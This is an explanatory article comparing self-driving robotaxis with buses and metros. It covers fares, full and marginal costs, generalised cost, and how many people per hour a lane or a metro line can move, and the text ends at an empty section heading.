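# Self-driving cars or public transport: cost, capacity and social benefit, and how the comparison changes if scarcity recedes

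## What is being compared and how to measure it

Self-driving cars and public transport both let people get around without driving. Public transport, which North Americans call transit, means shared vehicles open to everyone, usually on fixed routes and timetables. A self-driving car steers itself with software and sensors and needs nobody at the wheel. Such cars now carry paying passengers in many cities, most of them American or Chinese, and their spread has started an argument about whether cities should keep running buses and building railways. Some people expect self-driving cars to replace most public transport. Others think dense cities will still need trains and busways, and a third group would use each where it works best and charge for road space. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they measure different things, such as the cost of moving a vehicle rather than a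 person, or the price a rider pays rather than the cost to taxpayers and investors.

### The options

A private self-driving car belongs to a household, which keeps it for its own use. A robotaxi belongs to a fleet, and passengers hail it and pay by the trip, riding alone or with companions they chose. On a pooled ride, strangers with similar routes share one small vehicle. The trip is cheaper but slower, because the vehicle detours to pick up and drop off other passengers.

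An ordinary bus carries many more people than a car, along a fixed route and in the same lanes as other traffic. Mass transit is high-capacity public transport on its own track or lane, such as a metro or a busway that cars may not enter. The separate lane matters as much as the size of the vehicle, since a bus in a traffic jam moves no faster than the cars around it. Any of these vehicles could in principle run without a driver, and some metros already do, so comparing a future driverless car with today's bus would be unfair.

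### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, with about 4,000 cars, 15 metropolitan areas and more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Most of those rides are in California, where state data show about 357,000 a week in September (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Unnamed people told the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It lists 15 more American cities as next, plans to open in London and Tokyo, and in October closed a $5 billion loan to pay for growth (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into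 work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Tesla, its best-known American rival, began driverless rides only in 2025 and is far smaller. The nearly 250 square miles that Waymo added to its coverage in late October are about the size of Tesla's whole Houston zone, by Lambert's reckoning (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). In China the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities at home and abroad by October, some of them only for testing. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), against Waymo's 33 million miles in California alone. Two other Chinese firms, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run large fleets. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500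 by the end of the year, and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later (东方财富网, *Robotaxi双子星三季报*, 2026).

### Passenger-miles and vehicle-miles

A passenger-mile is one person carried one mile. A vehicle-mile is one vehicle driven one mile, whether or not anyone is aboard. If ten people each travel five miles, they travel 50 passenger-miles in total, whether they go by bus or by car. One bus would travel 5 vehicle-miles to carry them, while ten cars would travel 50.

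The choice of unit can reverse a cost comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that a bus costs $10 per mile driven and a car costs $2. The bus is five times as expensive per vehicle-mile. But with ten people on the bus and one in the car, the bus costs $1 per passenger-mile and the car $2. With only two people on the bus, its cost rises to $5 per passenger-mile, and the car is cheaper on either measure.

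The deciding measure is load, the average number of passengers aboard over all the miles a vehicle drives, including empty miles. Load is often lower than it looks from the pavement. A bus that takes 40 people into town in the morning and drives back empty has a load of 20, even though every passenger rode on a crowded bus. Robotaxis also drive empty miles. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million vehicle-miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard found that 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard. Their load was therefore 0.52 if every ride carried one person, or just over one if every ride carried two.

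The same data show that a service can shrink, grow slowly or grow quickly over the same three months, depending on the unit used. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% while its vehicle-miles rose by 18%. The average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles to 4.25, so the distance the cars drove with someone aboard rose by about 5%.

Passenger-miles also have a weakness, because a detour counts as extra output. If two neighbours each travel four miles in separate cars to places near each other, they produce 8 passenger-miles from 8 vehicle-miles. In a pooled ride, the vehicle might drive five miles, with each of them aboard for four and a half. Vehicle-miles fall to 5, which is a real saving, but passenger-miles rise to 9 even though the neighbours reach the same places as before. For pooled rides, it is safer to count the direct distance between each passenger's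 start and finish.

### Fare, operating cost, full cost and subsidy

The fare is what the rider pays, which can be well above or well below what the ride costs to provide. If a bus route costs $150 an hour in wages, energy and maintenance and carries 30 riders an hour, its operating cost is $5 a ride. With a fare of $2.50, the public pays the other $2.50 as a subsidy. Full cost also includes things that last for years, such as the bus and the depot. If those add $1 a ride, the full cost is $6 and the subsidy is $3.50. The gap between operating cost and full cost is much wider for a metro because full cost includes building the tunnels.

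Robotaxi companies have the same gap between operating cost and full cost, but investors cover it instead of taxpayers. A company has to buy its cars and develop the software. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimates that each of Waymo's newer vehicles costs $98,000 to $115,000 with sensors fitted. WeRide reports that its robotaxis in Guangzhou now earn more per vehicle than they cost to run. Yet the company as a whole lost 310 million yuan in the third quarter, and its research spending of 465 million yuan exceeded its entire revenue of 322 million, according to 东方财富网. Both results can be accurate because the per-vehicle figure leaves out company-wide costs such as research.

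Waymo's finances are harder to assess. Alphabet reports them within its Other Bets division, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter, as Hong noted. Those figures combine Waymo with other ventures, and the cost of current rides with the cost of expansion, so nobody can calculate a cost per ride from them. But they are a good reason not to assume that robotaxi fares cover the full cost of a ride.

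Average cost is the total divided by the number of rides, while marginal cost is what one more ride adds. On the bus route above, the average is $6, but a thirty-first rider who takes an empty seat adds only a few cents. Similarly, if five riders an hour switch to robotaxis, the agency loses $12.50 an hour in fares and saves almost nothing unless it runs fewer buses. Once the buses are full, however, the agency has to add another for the next rider, and marginal cost jumps above the average. A robotaxi fleet's marginal cost is steadier because every additional trip ties up a car for the ride and for the drive to the pickup.

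The right cost figure depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to drop a half-empty evening bus should use the amount that dropping it would save. A city considering a new metro should include the full cost of the tunnel. A city that dug its tunnel decades ago cannot recover that money, so it should leave it out when deciding whether to keep the trains running.

### Generalised cost

Money is only part of what a trip costs the person who makes it. Transport economists add the time, priced at what the traveller would pay to save it, and call the sum generalised cost:

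**Generalised cost = fare + value of time × (walking time + waiting time + riding time)**

If a robotaxi trip costs $18 and takes 24 minutes door to door, and a bus trip between the same two places costs $2.50 and takes 45 minutes, the robotaxi costs $15.50 more and saves 21 minutes, or 0.35 hours. Dividing $15.50 by 0.35 gives about $44, so the robotaxi is the better choice only for someone who values their time above about $44 an hour. If the robotaxi fare falls to $6, the price difference shrinks to $3.50 and the threshold drops to $10 an hour.

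| Value of time | Bus at $2.50 | Robotaxi at $18 | Robotaxi at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | $10.00 | $22.00 | $10.00 |
| $20 an hour | $17.50 | $26.00 | $14.00 |
| $44 an hour | $35.50 | $35.60 | $23.60 |
| $60 an hour | $47.50 | $42.00 | $30.00 |

The threshold is sensitive to factors unrelated to self-driving technology, such as how many people share the fare. If two friends split the $18 fare, each pays $9, compared with $2.50 on the bus, and the threshold for each falls from $44 to about $19.

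The simple formula also treats every minute alike, but most people would rather sit in a moving vehicle than stand at a stop. Analysts therefore weight waiting more heavily than riding, often at about double, and commonly do the same for walking. Suppose the 45-minute bus trip consists of 6 minutes walking, 9 waiting and 30 riding, and the 24-minute robotaxi trip consists of 5 minutes waiting and 19 riding. If walking and waiting count double, the bus trip is equivalent to 60 minutes of riding and the robotaxi trip to 29. The threshold for the $18 robotaxi then falls from $44 an hour to $30.

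More frequent buses raise the threshold. A rider who turns up at random waits on average for half the headway, which is the time between one vehicle and the next on the same route, so an average wait of 9 minutes implies a bus every 18. If the agency ran one every 6 minutes, the average wait would be 3 minutes and the whole trip would take 39. Under the unweighted formula, the robotaxi would then attract only people who value their time above $62 an hour. A robotaxi saves less time in a dense European or Asian city where buses and trains come every few minutes, which is one reason to be careful about applying American results there.

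### External cost

An external cost is a cost that a trip imposes on other people, such as delay, pollution or crash risk. Neither the fare nor the traveller's own time includes it. If a robotaxi joins a busy road and delays 200 other people by two seconds each, the total delay is almost seven minutes, worth about $2.20 at $20 an hour.

To judge a trip for society as a whole, an analyst replaces the fare with the cost of providing the ride, because a fare only moves money from one party to another, and then adds the traveller's time and the external cost. Return to the $6 robotaxi, suppose that its fare does cover its full cost, and value everyone's time at $20 an hour. The trip costs $6 for the ride, $8 for the passenger's time and $2.20 for the delay to others, or $16.20 in all. The bus trip costs $6 for the ride at its average full cost and $15 for the passenger's time, which makes $21.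 (Each bus rider's share of the delay that the bus causes is small, and the sum leaves it out.)

The robotaxi is better on those figures. But if the bus is already running with spare seats, one more rider adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, and the bus trip costs society about $15, less than the robotaxi. So a passenger can be right to take tonight's bus even if it is doubtful whether the city should run that bus next year.

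### Post-scarcity

Full post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods and services cost almost nothing to produce. Partial post-scarcity applies to only some inputs. For example, labour, vehicles and energy might become nearly free while space on a city street stays as limited as it is now. Cheaper inputs would lower the fares in the worked trip above, but would not by themselves shorten either journey.

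## The case that self-driving cars will replace most public transport

People who expect self-driving cars to replace public transport argue that, without the cost of a driver, a private door-to-door ride could cost about as much as a seat on a bus, and few people would then choose to wait at a stop. Their best-known critic, the public transport consultant Jarrett Walker, accepts part of this argument. In *Should We Let Public Transit Die?* (2025), he called the fully driverless vehicle "the only car-based technology that could change the equation", but noted that Waymo's fares were nowhere near as low as a bus fare.

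### The strong claim and the modest one

The strong form of the claim is that self-driving cars will replace all public transport. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, came close to this in 2024 when he said that "buses will not be needed" once Tesla's cars drive unsupervised. A commentary in Fortune (2024) quoted and disputed his remark. Joffe (2025), in *Urbanists can slow but not stop our transportation progress*, expected driverless taxis and other new technology to eventually replace California's trains and buses. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *The end of public transportation. The future of public transportation*, makes an exception only for long-distance rail.

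The modest version of the claim is that self-driving cars will replace all public transport except rail in the biggest cities. Randal O'Toole, then a senior fellow at the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, held roughly this view. In *Transit is dead. Let's prepare for the next mobility revolution*, O'Toole (2016) predicted that public transport would disappear except in places too dense for cars, which in the United States meant mainly New York. In a Cato report the following year, he gave 2030 as the date for this change.

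Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, has softened his forecast. In 2007, in *The end of public transit*, he predicted "the possible death of public transit in 10-15 years time". About a decade later, in *The Future of Mass/Public Transit*, he expected timetabled lines to lose most of their riders but thought people would still share vehicles at rush hour, with large buses and trains on some routes.

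Some supporters of public transport also want to eliminate buses. *will driverless cars abolish buses?*, a 2012 exchange on Walker's blog, quotes a writer named Grush, who wanted small self-driving vehicles to replace every bus, taxi and streetcar between people's homes and the railway station. Walker's correspondent had heard similar views from city planners who considered themselves progressive.

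By 2026 the advocates had become blunter. Walker's *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument* (2026) responds to a social media post by someone who appears to work on optics for Tesla's self-driving cars. Walker warns that many people find the argument very compelling, especially suburbanites who have ridden in a robotaxi and see mostly empty buses go by. Waymo itself, however, says it aims to complement the existing network in London, according to TransportXtra's *The future of road safety?* (2026).

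The forecasts have a poor record on timing. The period Templeton forecast ended in 2022, and O'Toole's date is a little over three years away. American ridership was already falling when O'Toole wrote, and had dropped 4.4% between 2014 and 2016, but robotaxis are still too few to have replaced much public transport. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* put the number of robotaxis in the country in 2026 at fewer than 4,000, compared with 285 million registered vehicles.

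### Empty buses

Templeton pointed out in 2007 that packed vehicles are very efficient, but an agency that wants to keep its rush-hour passengers must also run large vehicles nearly empty for much of the day, so that those passengers can rely on getting home. In his later essay he added that the average American bus system uses more energy per passenger than the average private car.

O'Toole blamed the way agencies raise money. To collect taxes from a whole county, they had to serve all of it, including suburbs where nearly everyone drives. He reported that the average number of people aboard an American bus fell by 25% between 1970 and 2015, and that public transport carried less than 1% of passenger travel in the vast majority of urban areas. Only 8% of jobs were in downtowns, where fixed routes work best.

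That 1% also helps defend the modest claim against the objection that cities have no room for more cars. Suppose public transport carries one passenger-mile in every 100, and ordinary cars carry the other 99 with 1.67 people aboard, the average O'Toole used. Those cars drive about 59 vehicle-miles. Robotaxis carrying as many passengers per vehicle-mile as Waymo's California fleet, somewhere between a half and one, would add one or two vehicle-miles to carry the public transport passengers. Traffic would rise by 2% or 3%, though by more on roads into downtown at rush hour.

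A bus's empty seats justify replacing it only if the replacement wastes less. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles empty, so the cost of a mostly empty bus has to be compared with the cost of several small cars, including their empty miles. Walker partly agrees with the advocates about the weakest routes. He wrote in 2012 that agencies run those buses to give isolated people some service, and that most of the agencies he had worked with would be delighted to hand them over to something cheaper. Dense European and Asian cities where buses stay busy all day have few such routes.

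### A ride without transfers

The LessWrong post argues that a vehicle carrying more than about ten passengers must stop often and take an indirect route to suit them all, so grouping people who are going to different places only wastes their time. Templeton lists no waiting, a direct route and privacy among the car's advantages. The car lowers the generalised cost of a trip by removing most of the walking and waiting.

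Detours can make school bus rides very long. Miller and Riggs (2026), in *Driverless Vehicles Should Replace the School Bus*, describe a route in Madison County, North Carolina, where in 2023 the first high-school pupil boarded at 4:51 a.m. and reached school at 8:04. They blame a shortage of drivers, which forces districts to run a few long routes instead of many short ones. Madison County is an extreme case, and in another district they describe, the average morning ride took 32 minutes. Still, smaller driverless vehicles would plainly help on routes like Madison County's, and that benefit does not depend on any city giving up its trains.

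For the car to win more generally, it has to stay faster even after bus passengers have switched to cars. In 2007 Templeton asserted that automatic cars "will not suffer congestion", but in a later essay he conceded that roads might not have enough capacity at rush hour for at least the first decade. The car also has to arrive promptly, even when everyone wants one.

### Why buses are big

The most original of these arguments is that buses are large because drivers are expensive. Templeton wrote that labour can make up more than 70% of a public transport system's operating cost, so agencies spread each driver's wage over as many seats as possible. Riders would prefer vehicles half the size that came twice as often, but those would need twice as many drivers.

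Suppose, for example, 40 people an hour want to travel a route, a trip takes an hour, and a driver costs $40 an hour. One 40-seat bus costs $1 per rider in wages, and people who turn up at random wait half an hour on average. Four ten-seat vans cut the average wait to seven and a half minutes but raise the wage cost to $4 per rider. Without drivers, that $3 difference disappears, and the agency would choose the vans unless four small vehicles cost much more to buy and run than one large one.

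Templeton took the idea further with an example in which small self-driving cars collect 10 to 16 commuters from their homes and bring them to a lot near a highway within seconds of one another. The commuters step straight into a van with a door for each row, ride non-stop to the edge of downtown, and change into other small cars for the last few blocks. Outside rush hour, most people would ride alone from door to door. Because the fleet would include vehicles of many sizes, an operator would rarely have to send out a large one half empty.

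However, his commuters change vehicles twice, and he notes in the same essay that people try hard to avoid transfers and are especially reluctant to make two. He answers that a transfer with no wait is hardly a transfer. That may be right, but avoiding the wait depends on sixteen people leaving home on time every day, and on traffic.

Experience with human drivers fits Templeton's account of why buses are big. The Amalgamated Transit Union's *The False Promise of Microtransit* reports on vans that passengers summon with an app. In Los Angeles County in 2023, such a service cost almost eight times as much per passenger as the agency's weakest fixed routes, and more than three times as much even after the agency cut costs. The union represents bus drivers and has an interest in the result, but an advocate of driverless vans can accept its figures, since they show small vehicles failing for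 the reason Templeton gave. His argument does require the wage bill to vanish rather than move to remote operators, cleaners and mechanics. He also accepts that buses and trains can lose their drivers, so his case against large vehicles rests on their empty seats outside rush hour.

### Paying riders instead of agencies

If private rides were cheap, a city could stop running buses and help people pay for rides instead. Templeton proposed vouchers that passengers could spend with any provider. O'Toole wanted an "orderly phase-out" of publicly funded services, with any remaining subsidy going to people on low incomes. He put American transit subsidies at nearly $50 billion a year, or 76% of the industry's costs.

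By a rough calculation from O'Toole's figures, the subsidy came to about $4.75 for each of the 10.5 billion rides in 2015, and riders paid about $1.50 more. A robotaxi would have to cover an average public transport trip of five or six miles for about $6.25, in the prices of that time, to leave riders and taxpayers no worse off. Some of the subsidy would not be available for robotaxis, because taxpayers would still owe the agencies' debts and pension obligations. O'Toole himself warned that these would be large, and New York's agency alone had $37 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2016.

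Voters would also have to support the change, but in November 2026 five counties in the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo's home region, overwhelmingly approved a sales tax to rescue public transport, according to Rasmus (2026), in *BART General Manager*. The head of the region's BART trains said that the cuts the agency had warned of would not happen. Joffe had argued against this kind of funding the year before. The vote is evidence that people will pay to keep public transport, but they may not choose to ride it in ten years' time.

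### Rail as a long commitment

A robotaxi company can move its cars to another suburb next month or sell some of them, while a city that builds a railway is committed to it for decades. According to O'Toole's report, rail infrastructure lasts about 30 years before it needs a thorough rebuild, and cities rarely plan for the cost. The oldest lines of the Washington Metro turned 30 in 2006, and by 2013 smoke was filling its tunnels about twice a month because water was short-circuiting the power supply. O'Toole also cites a precedent for replacement in the more than a thousand American cities that scrapped their streetcars between 1910 and 1973, mostly in favour of buses, which could reach a new neighbourhood without new track.

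He concluded that agencies should build no more rail and should replace most existing lines with buses as the lines wear out. Templeton would keep the rail corridors but pave strips beside the rails so that vans could use the long gaps between trains.

Flexibility is valuable if demand is likely to shift during the life of the line. That is a reasonable bet for a suburban line that never filled, but being able to move service elsewhere is worth very little on a metro line that has been crowded for 50 years. Waiting also delays any benefit from a new line. O'Toole advised cities in 2016 not to commit to rail that was "likely to soon be obsolete", and a city that took his advice has now gone ten years without the line, while robotaxis serve only some American cities.

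### People who cannot drive

James O'Malley, a British journalist, makes the moral case in *The social justice case for self-driving cars*. He describes a holiday in Kuala Lumpur, where a five-kilometre taxi ride for three people cost £1.42, slightly less than one bus fare in London. He and his companions stopped thinking about the price of getting around, which was low because Malaysian drivers earn little by British standards. He argues that self-driving cars could let everyone everywhere travel like that, which he calls "abundant mobility". In his view, old people could stay close to their families, and those with the least money would gain the most.

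The gains will reach poor, isolated and disabled people only if fares are affordable, cars operate where these people live, and disabled passengers can use the vehicles without a driver's help. All three conditions are in doubt. Walker points out that small towns and rural areas, where isolated people could benefit most, appear likely to get service last. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, notes that an old used car may remain cheaper for a while than the same amount of robotaxi travel, and that humans have so far handled the wide range of passengers' needs better than robots. For wheelchair users, Templeton proposes a small vehicle that they can roll straight into.

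O'Malley does not think cheap robotaxis should replace public transport. He says a separate car for every traveller would be unworkable in central London, expects trains, trams and buses to keep an important role, and suggests charging for road space. He also supports driverless buses in *Twitter's transport experts are wrong, and I know better than them*. A reader can accept all his points about the elderly and the poor and still reject both versions of the replacement claim.

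### Whether a detailed story is evidence

The LessWrong post describes a future in which fleets own all the cars. The cars are light and cheap because they never crash, their software is public, and they pass through junctions without stopping, "like schools of fish". The first commenter called this a textbook case of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one. Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. For example, five independent predictions that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all coming true.

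Another commenter replied that the details were not independent, since many of them follow from cars driving themselves. The author added that the post was not a prediction, and that if one detail turned out wrong, others could lead to a similar place. Both replies have some merit. Buses might still lose their passengers even if the software stayed private and some households kept their own cars. For details like these, the objection applies only to how the post presents its case.

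Walker made a related complaint in an older post, *driverless cars and the limitations of the “complete imagined future”*. Such stories describe the finished future without explaining how a city gets there, he wrote, and they assume that the car's competitors will not change in the meantime. The second assumption weakens the argument, because comparing a driverless car with a bus that still has a driver leaves out the bus's largest possible saving.

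The argument also depends on the junctions, because grouping passengers wastes their time only if the post's cars never queue. If they do queue, a bus in its own lane saves its passengers time. When a commenter asked whether the cars could also weave through pedestrians, the author conceded that ordinary crossings might have to stay, but doubted that they were what held traffic up. The strong claim depends on the author being right about this even in the middle of Manhattan or Tokyo, while the modest claim depends on it only in places where few people ride the bus today.

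## The case that dense cities will go on needing mass transit

Jarrett Walker's main objection to the replacement claim is that a dense city has no room for everyone to use a robotaxi, however cheap the rides are (*no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities*, 2014). A dense city has little space per person. A car carrying one or two people fills most of a lane, while a bus can carry 60 people and a train several hundred. Replacing the driver with software doesn't make the car smaller, and as Walker wrote, "technology never changes facts of geometry". He granted that driverless cars would use road space better than private cars do, but thought the gain would be small compared with that from a good metro. He also expected driverless cars to run short at busy times because, like shared bicycles, many would be in the wrong part of the city.

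Walker still held this view in September 2026, writing, "In dense cities, if everyone uses a car, nobody moves." So many trips start and end on each block that traffic fills whatever space the city provides. He concluded that every dense city will have to limit cars, by charging for road space or by giving lanes to buses and bicycles.

### Suburban freeways and "elite projection"

Walker now extends the argument to long trips across suburbs. Many low-density suburbs have manageable traffic on local streets but terrible traffic on freeways, because long trips from a wide area converge on a few roads. Those trips would still converge on the same roads if the cars were driverless.

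In Houston, a sprawling city, buses sped up from 26 to 51 miles an hour at peak times after several freeways gained lanes restricted to buses and certain other vehicles, according to the National Academies' *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual*. This suggests that a bus on a clear lane can be useful even where homes are far apart. Passengers still have to reach the bus, though, and a robotaxi might be the best way to do that.

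Walker thinks people miss the problem of space because of "elite projection", the belief among fortunate and influential people that whatever suits them would suit everyone. In *The Dangers of Elite Projection* (2017) he recalls presenting a bus plan to the board of a suburban agency in California. A board member from the area's wealthiest city asked whether the plan would make him leave his BMW in the driveway. It would not, but Walker thought this a poor test because a bus network can't rely on multimillionaires for its ridership. In *Elite Projection* he made a similar complaint about Elon Musk's proposed car tunnels, which he thought would carry too few people to matter in a big city.

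Applied to robotaxis, the charge is that a passenger learns little from a comfortable ride today about a city in which everybody rides that way. A wealthy passenger's opinion of robotaxis could still be right, depending on how many people a road can carry. In 2014 one of Walker's readers complained that he had made this argument about capacity many times without giving figures.

### People per hour

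TRB, the National Academies branch responsible for the manual, defines person capacity as the most people that vehicles can carry past a point in a given time, without unreasonable delay and with reasonable certainty. It equals vehicles per hour multiplied by people per vehicle.

The *Transit Street Design Guide* from NACTO, an association of American city transport departments, assumes that a city street lane carries 600 to 800 cars an hour, with one or two people in each car. A freeway lane can carry about 2,400 cars an hour, according to *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a chapter of the Texas transport department's traffic manual. For busways and metros, the Institute for Transportation and Development Policy (ITDP) has collected peak-hour passenger numbers at the busiest point of each line. ITDP promotes busways, but its list includes many that carry few people.

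| One direction, peak hour | People per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Street lane, cars | 600–1,600 | Planning range, NACTO |
| Freeway lane, cars | 2,400–4,000 | 2,400 cars with 1 to 1.67 people each |
| Bus lane, downtown street | up to 6,450 | Planning maximum, National Academies |
| Bus lane, main road | up to 8,700 | Planning maximum, National Academies |
| Busway, Los Angeles | 2,357 | Ridership, ITDP |
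| Busway, Bogotá | 37,700 | Ridership, ITDP |
| Metro, San Francisco (BART) | 6,200 | Ridership, ITDP |
| Metro, London (Victoria line) | 25,000 | Ridership, ITDP |
| Metro, Hong Kong (two tracks each way) | 84,000 | Ridership, ITDP |

The maximum capacity given for a downtown bus lane assumes 100 buses an hour, each with 43 seated passengers and about half that number standing. At that rate the buses queue behind one another. With 60 buses an hour and nobody standing, the lane carries 2,580 people an hour, still far more than a lane of cars carries on the same street. Longer or double-deck buses would raise these figures by a third to a half.

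Busways usually reach their limit at stations, where each bus has to wait for the one in front to finish loading. Bogotá avoids this with passing lanes at stations and express buses that skip stops. Without passing lanes, a busway carries about 8,000 to 10,000 people an hour before crowding becomes severe.

The ridership figures measure use rather than capacity, and many American lines are far from full. Buses and trains save space only when they are frequent and well filled. The Los Angeles busway moves about as many people as a freeway lane of solo drivers. According to NACTO's *Transit Frequency and Volume*, buses that run every two to six minutes on an ordinary street carry 500 to 2,000 passengers an hour, which is roughly what a lane of cars carries.

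### A lane of robotaxis against a metro line

Traffic engineers commonly assume that a lane can carry at most 1,900 vehicles per hour of green light. Suppose they are all robotaxis, with passengers aboard for 54% of their miles and an average of 1.4 people on those miles. Over all their miles, they then average about 0.75 passengers each, so the lane moves about 1,400 people per hour of green light. The 54% is close to Waymo's figure in California, and Streetsblog USA's *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People* (2026) gives a similar one for 2025.

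Automation might quadruple the number of vehicles a lane can carry, according to an estimate from a New York Times article by Emily Badger, cited in Electronic Design's *Autonomous vehicles seem poor alternative to public transportation*. The lane would then move about 5,700 people an hour. Washington's Orange Line carried about 2.7 times as many at peak times in 2016. Kevin DeGood of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours public transport, puts the figure at 15,400 an hour.

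The calculation leaves out several things, including red lights, an omission that favors the cars. If the light is green half the time, the lane moves only about 700 people an hour at today's flow, and the Orange Line carries as many people as 22 such lanes.

The average load, however, understates how many people robotaxis would carry downtown at rush hour. In the morning, most cars heading downtown would have someone aboard, and the empty ones would be driving the other way. If every inbound car carried 1.4 people, the quadrupled lane would move 10,600 people, and with two in each car it would match the Orange Line.

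A road can also have several lanes. Three inbound lanes at 5,700 people each would carry more than the Orange Line, if nobody else needed them. A metro tunnel, however, takes up almost no street space, and Washington's line is not especially busy. New York's 4 and 5 express trains carry 30,200 people an hour on one track, by ITDP's count. Some people have proposed paving the New York subway for driverless cars, but a paved lane in that tunnel would carry about a third as many people as the trains do, even with quadrupled flow and 1.4 people in every car. (Cheap new tunnels would be a different matter, because they would add road space.)

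### Shorter gaps and platoons

The most common reply to Walker is that computers react faster than people, so driverless cars can follow one another more closely. If the cars also exchange signals, they can travel in platoons, groups that keep very short gaps and brake together. When a light turns green, a whole platoon can set off at once instead of one car after another. A reader called logan5 made this argument in a comment on Walker's 2014 post. He wrote that half the people travelling into and out of his city's downtown at rush hour used public transport and half used cars, so the streets would need only twice their present capacity to replace every bus and train. He expected junctions to handle at least four times as many cars.

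His test is fairer to cars than a comparison with a single metro line, because it requires only enough room for the people who now use public transport. But shorter gaps help much less on city streets than on freeways, because at low speeds a car's own length is a larger share of the road it takes up. At 1,900 vehicles an hour, a car passes every 1.9 seconds, and quadrupling the flow cuts that to just under half a second. Cars 15 feet long would then have about 27 feet between them at 60 miles an hour, but just over two feet at 25 miles an hour.

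Official estimates of the gain in freeway capacity are well below a quadrupling. TxDOT puts it at up to 33%, from 2,400 to 3,200 vehicles an hour, if every vehicle is automated and connected to the others. The gain could be larger on roads with narrow lanes or no shoulder, where human drivers leave more room. If capacity on city streets also rose by 33%, the Orange Line would still carry as many people as about eight lanes of robotaxis with no red lights.

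The Texas figures come from the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference on how much traffic roads can carry. The manual's estimates rest on *Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2022), a study for Oregon and other states that used microsimulation, which models each vehicle separately. A related paper, *Developing Highway Capacity Manual Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Traffic*, tests many scenarios because much about how these vehicles will behave is uncertain. The 33% is therefore a planning assumption based on simulation rather than measured traffic.

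Any gain in road capacity also depends on whether the cars communicate with each other. According to the Transportation Pooled Fund, through which the states paid for the work, neither automation nor connection is likely to raise highway capacity much without the other. *Regulating Robotaxis* illustrates the difference between the two with an anecdote. A Waymo carrying one of the writers could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind.

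Most traffic will be a mix of self-driving and human-driven cars for a long time, since robotaxis are still a tiny share of American vehicles. In *How Connected Automated Vehicles May Change Freeway Capacities*, Kittelson, the engineering firm that led the research, expects full adoption only after 2050, and then perhaps only on dedicated roads. The forecast is undated and adoption may come sooner, but even a sudden improvement in the software would not replace the older cars.

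Models differ on what happens in the meantime. U.S. DOT's *Modeling Study on Connected and Fully Automated Vehicle Platoons* (2024) describes a gain of up to 31% in the capacity of a freeway lane when half the vehicles can form platoons. But *Will robo-taxis cause radical disruption* (Schmitz, Hoppe and colleagues) found that capacity at a city junction would fall if driverless cars shared the road with human drivers under today's rules. The driverless cars obeyed the speed limit and kept the legal distance, which many human drivers do not. The platoon study assumed very short gaps between cars. So the result depends on how closely the law, and companies worried about liability, let driverless cars follow one another.

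### Junctions and people on foot

Schmitz and colleagues, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, also made the boldest claim for cars, based on a simulation of a real junction in Frankfurt with only driverless cars. Capacity fell by about 25% under today's rules but rose tenfold in most situations under rules rewritten for driverless cars. With safety margins added, the increase was five- to tenfold. They acknowledged that the city would have to ban human drivers, at least at peak times or on the busiest roads.

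At the upper end of that range, a typical street lane would carry 7,000 cars an hour instead of 700. At 25 miles an hour, 15-foot cars would have four feet between them, and no cross traffic could get through. A fivefold increase is more plausible, with gaps of about 23 feet.

In a comment on Walker's 2014 post, the traffic engineer Zoltána Dosztál-Connell suggested judging any street technology by how many people it gets through the busiest junction in one cycle of the lights. At critical junctions in inner London, she wrote, each cycle of 60 to 90 seconds moves several full buses carrying two or three hundred people, plus 30 to 50 people in cars and taxis. Moving everyone by car would therefore mean carrying about seven times as many people in cars as now, although removing the buses would free some space. An increase of that size is within the Frankfurt range only if every car is driverless.

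The lights also give pedestrians time to cross, and the article on the Frankfurt model does not mention pedestrians. Another of Walker's readers described a left turn in Central Square, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where drivers edge through the crowd by making eye contact. He thought a driverless car might wait for hours. A second reader answered that a car that gives way is what such a place needs. Robotaxis have since shown that they can drive in busy downtowns, so the first reader was too pessimistic about the technology. But cars that always give way get fewer people through a crowded junction, and pedestrians who trust them to stop have less reason to wait for a gap.

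Buses have the same problem where cars turn right across their lane. The National Academies calculate that a bus lane's capacity drops sharply as more cars turn and more people cross, because the turning cars wait for the pedestrians and the buses wait for the cars. Driverless cars would cause the same delay if they turned there.

Engineers expect automation to help at junctions. According to McTrans' *December Newsletter* (2021), the latest edition of the Highway Capacity Manual includes adjustments for connected, automated vehicles at traffic lights and roundabouts as well as on freeways, and the gain grows with the share of such vehicles. A moderate gain of that kind would help buses as well as cars.

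### Smaller cars and fuller cars

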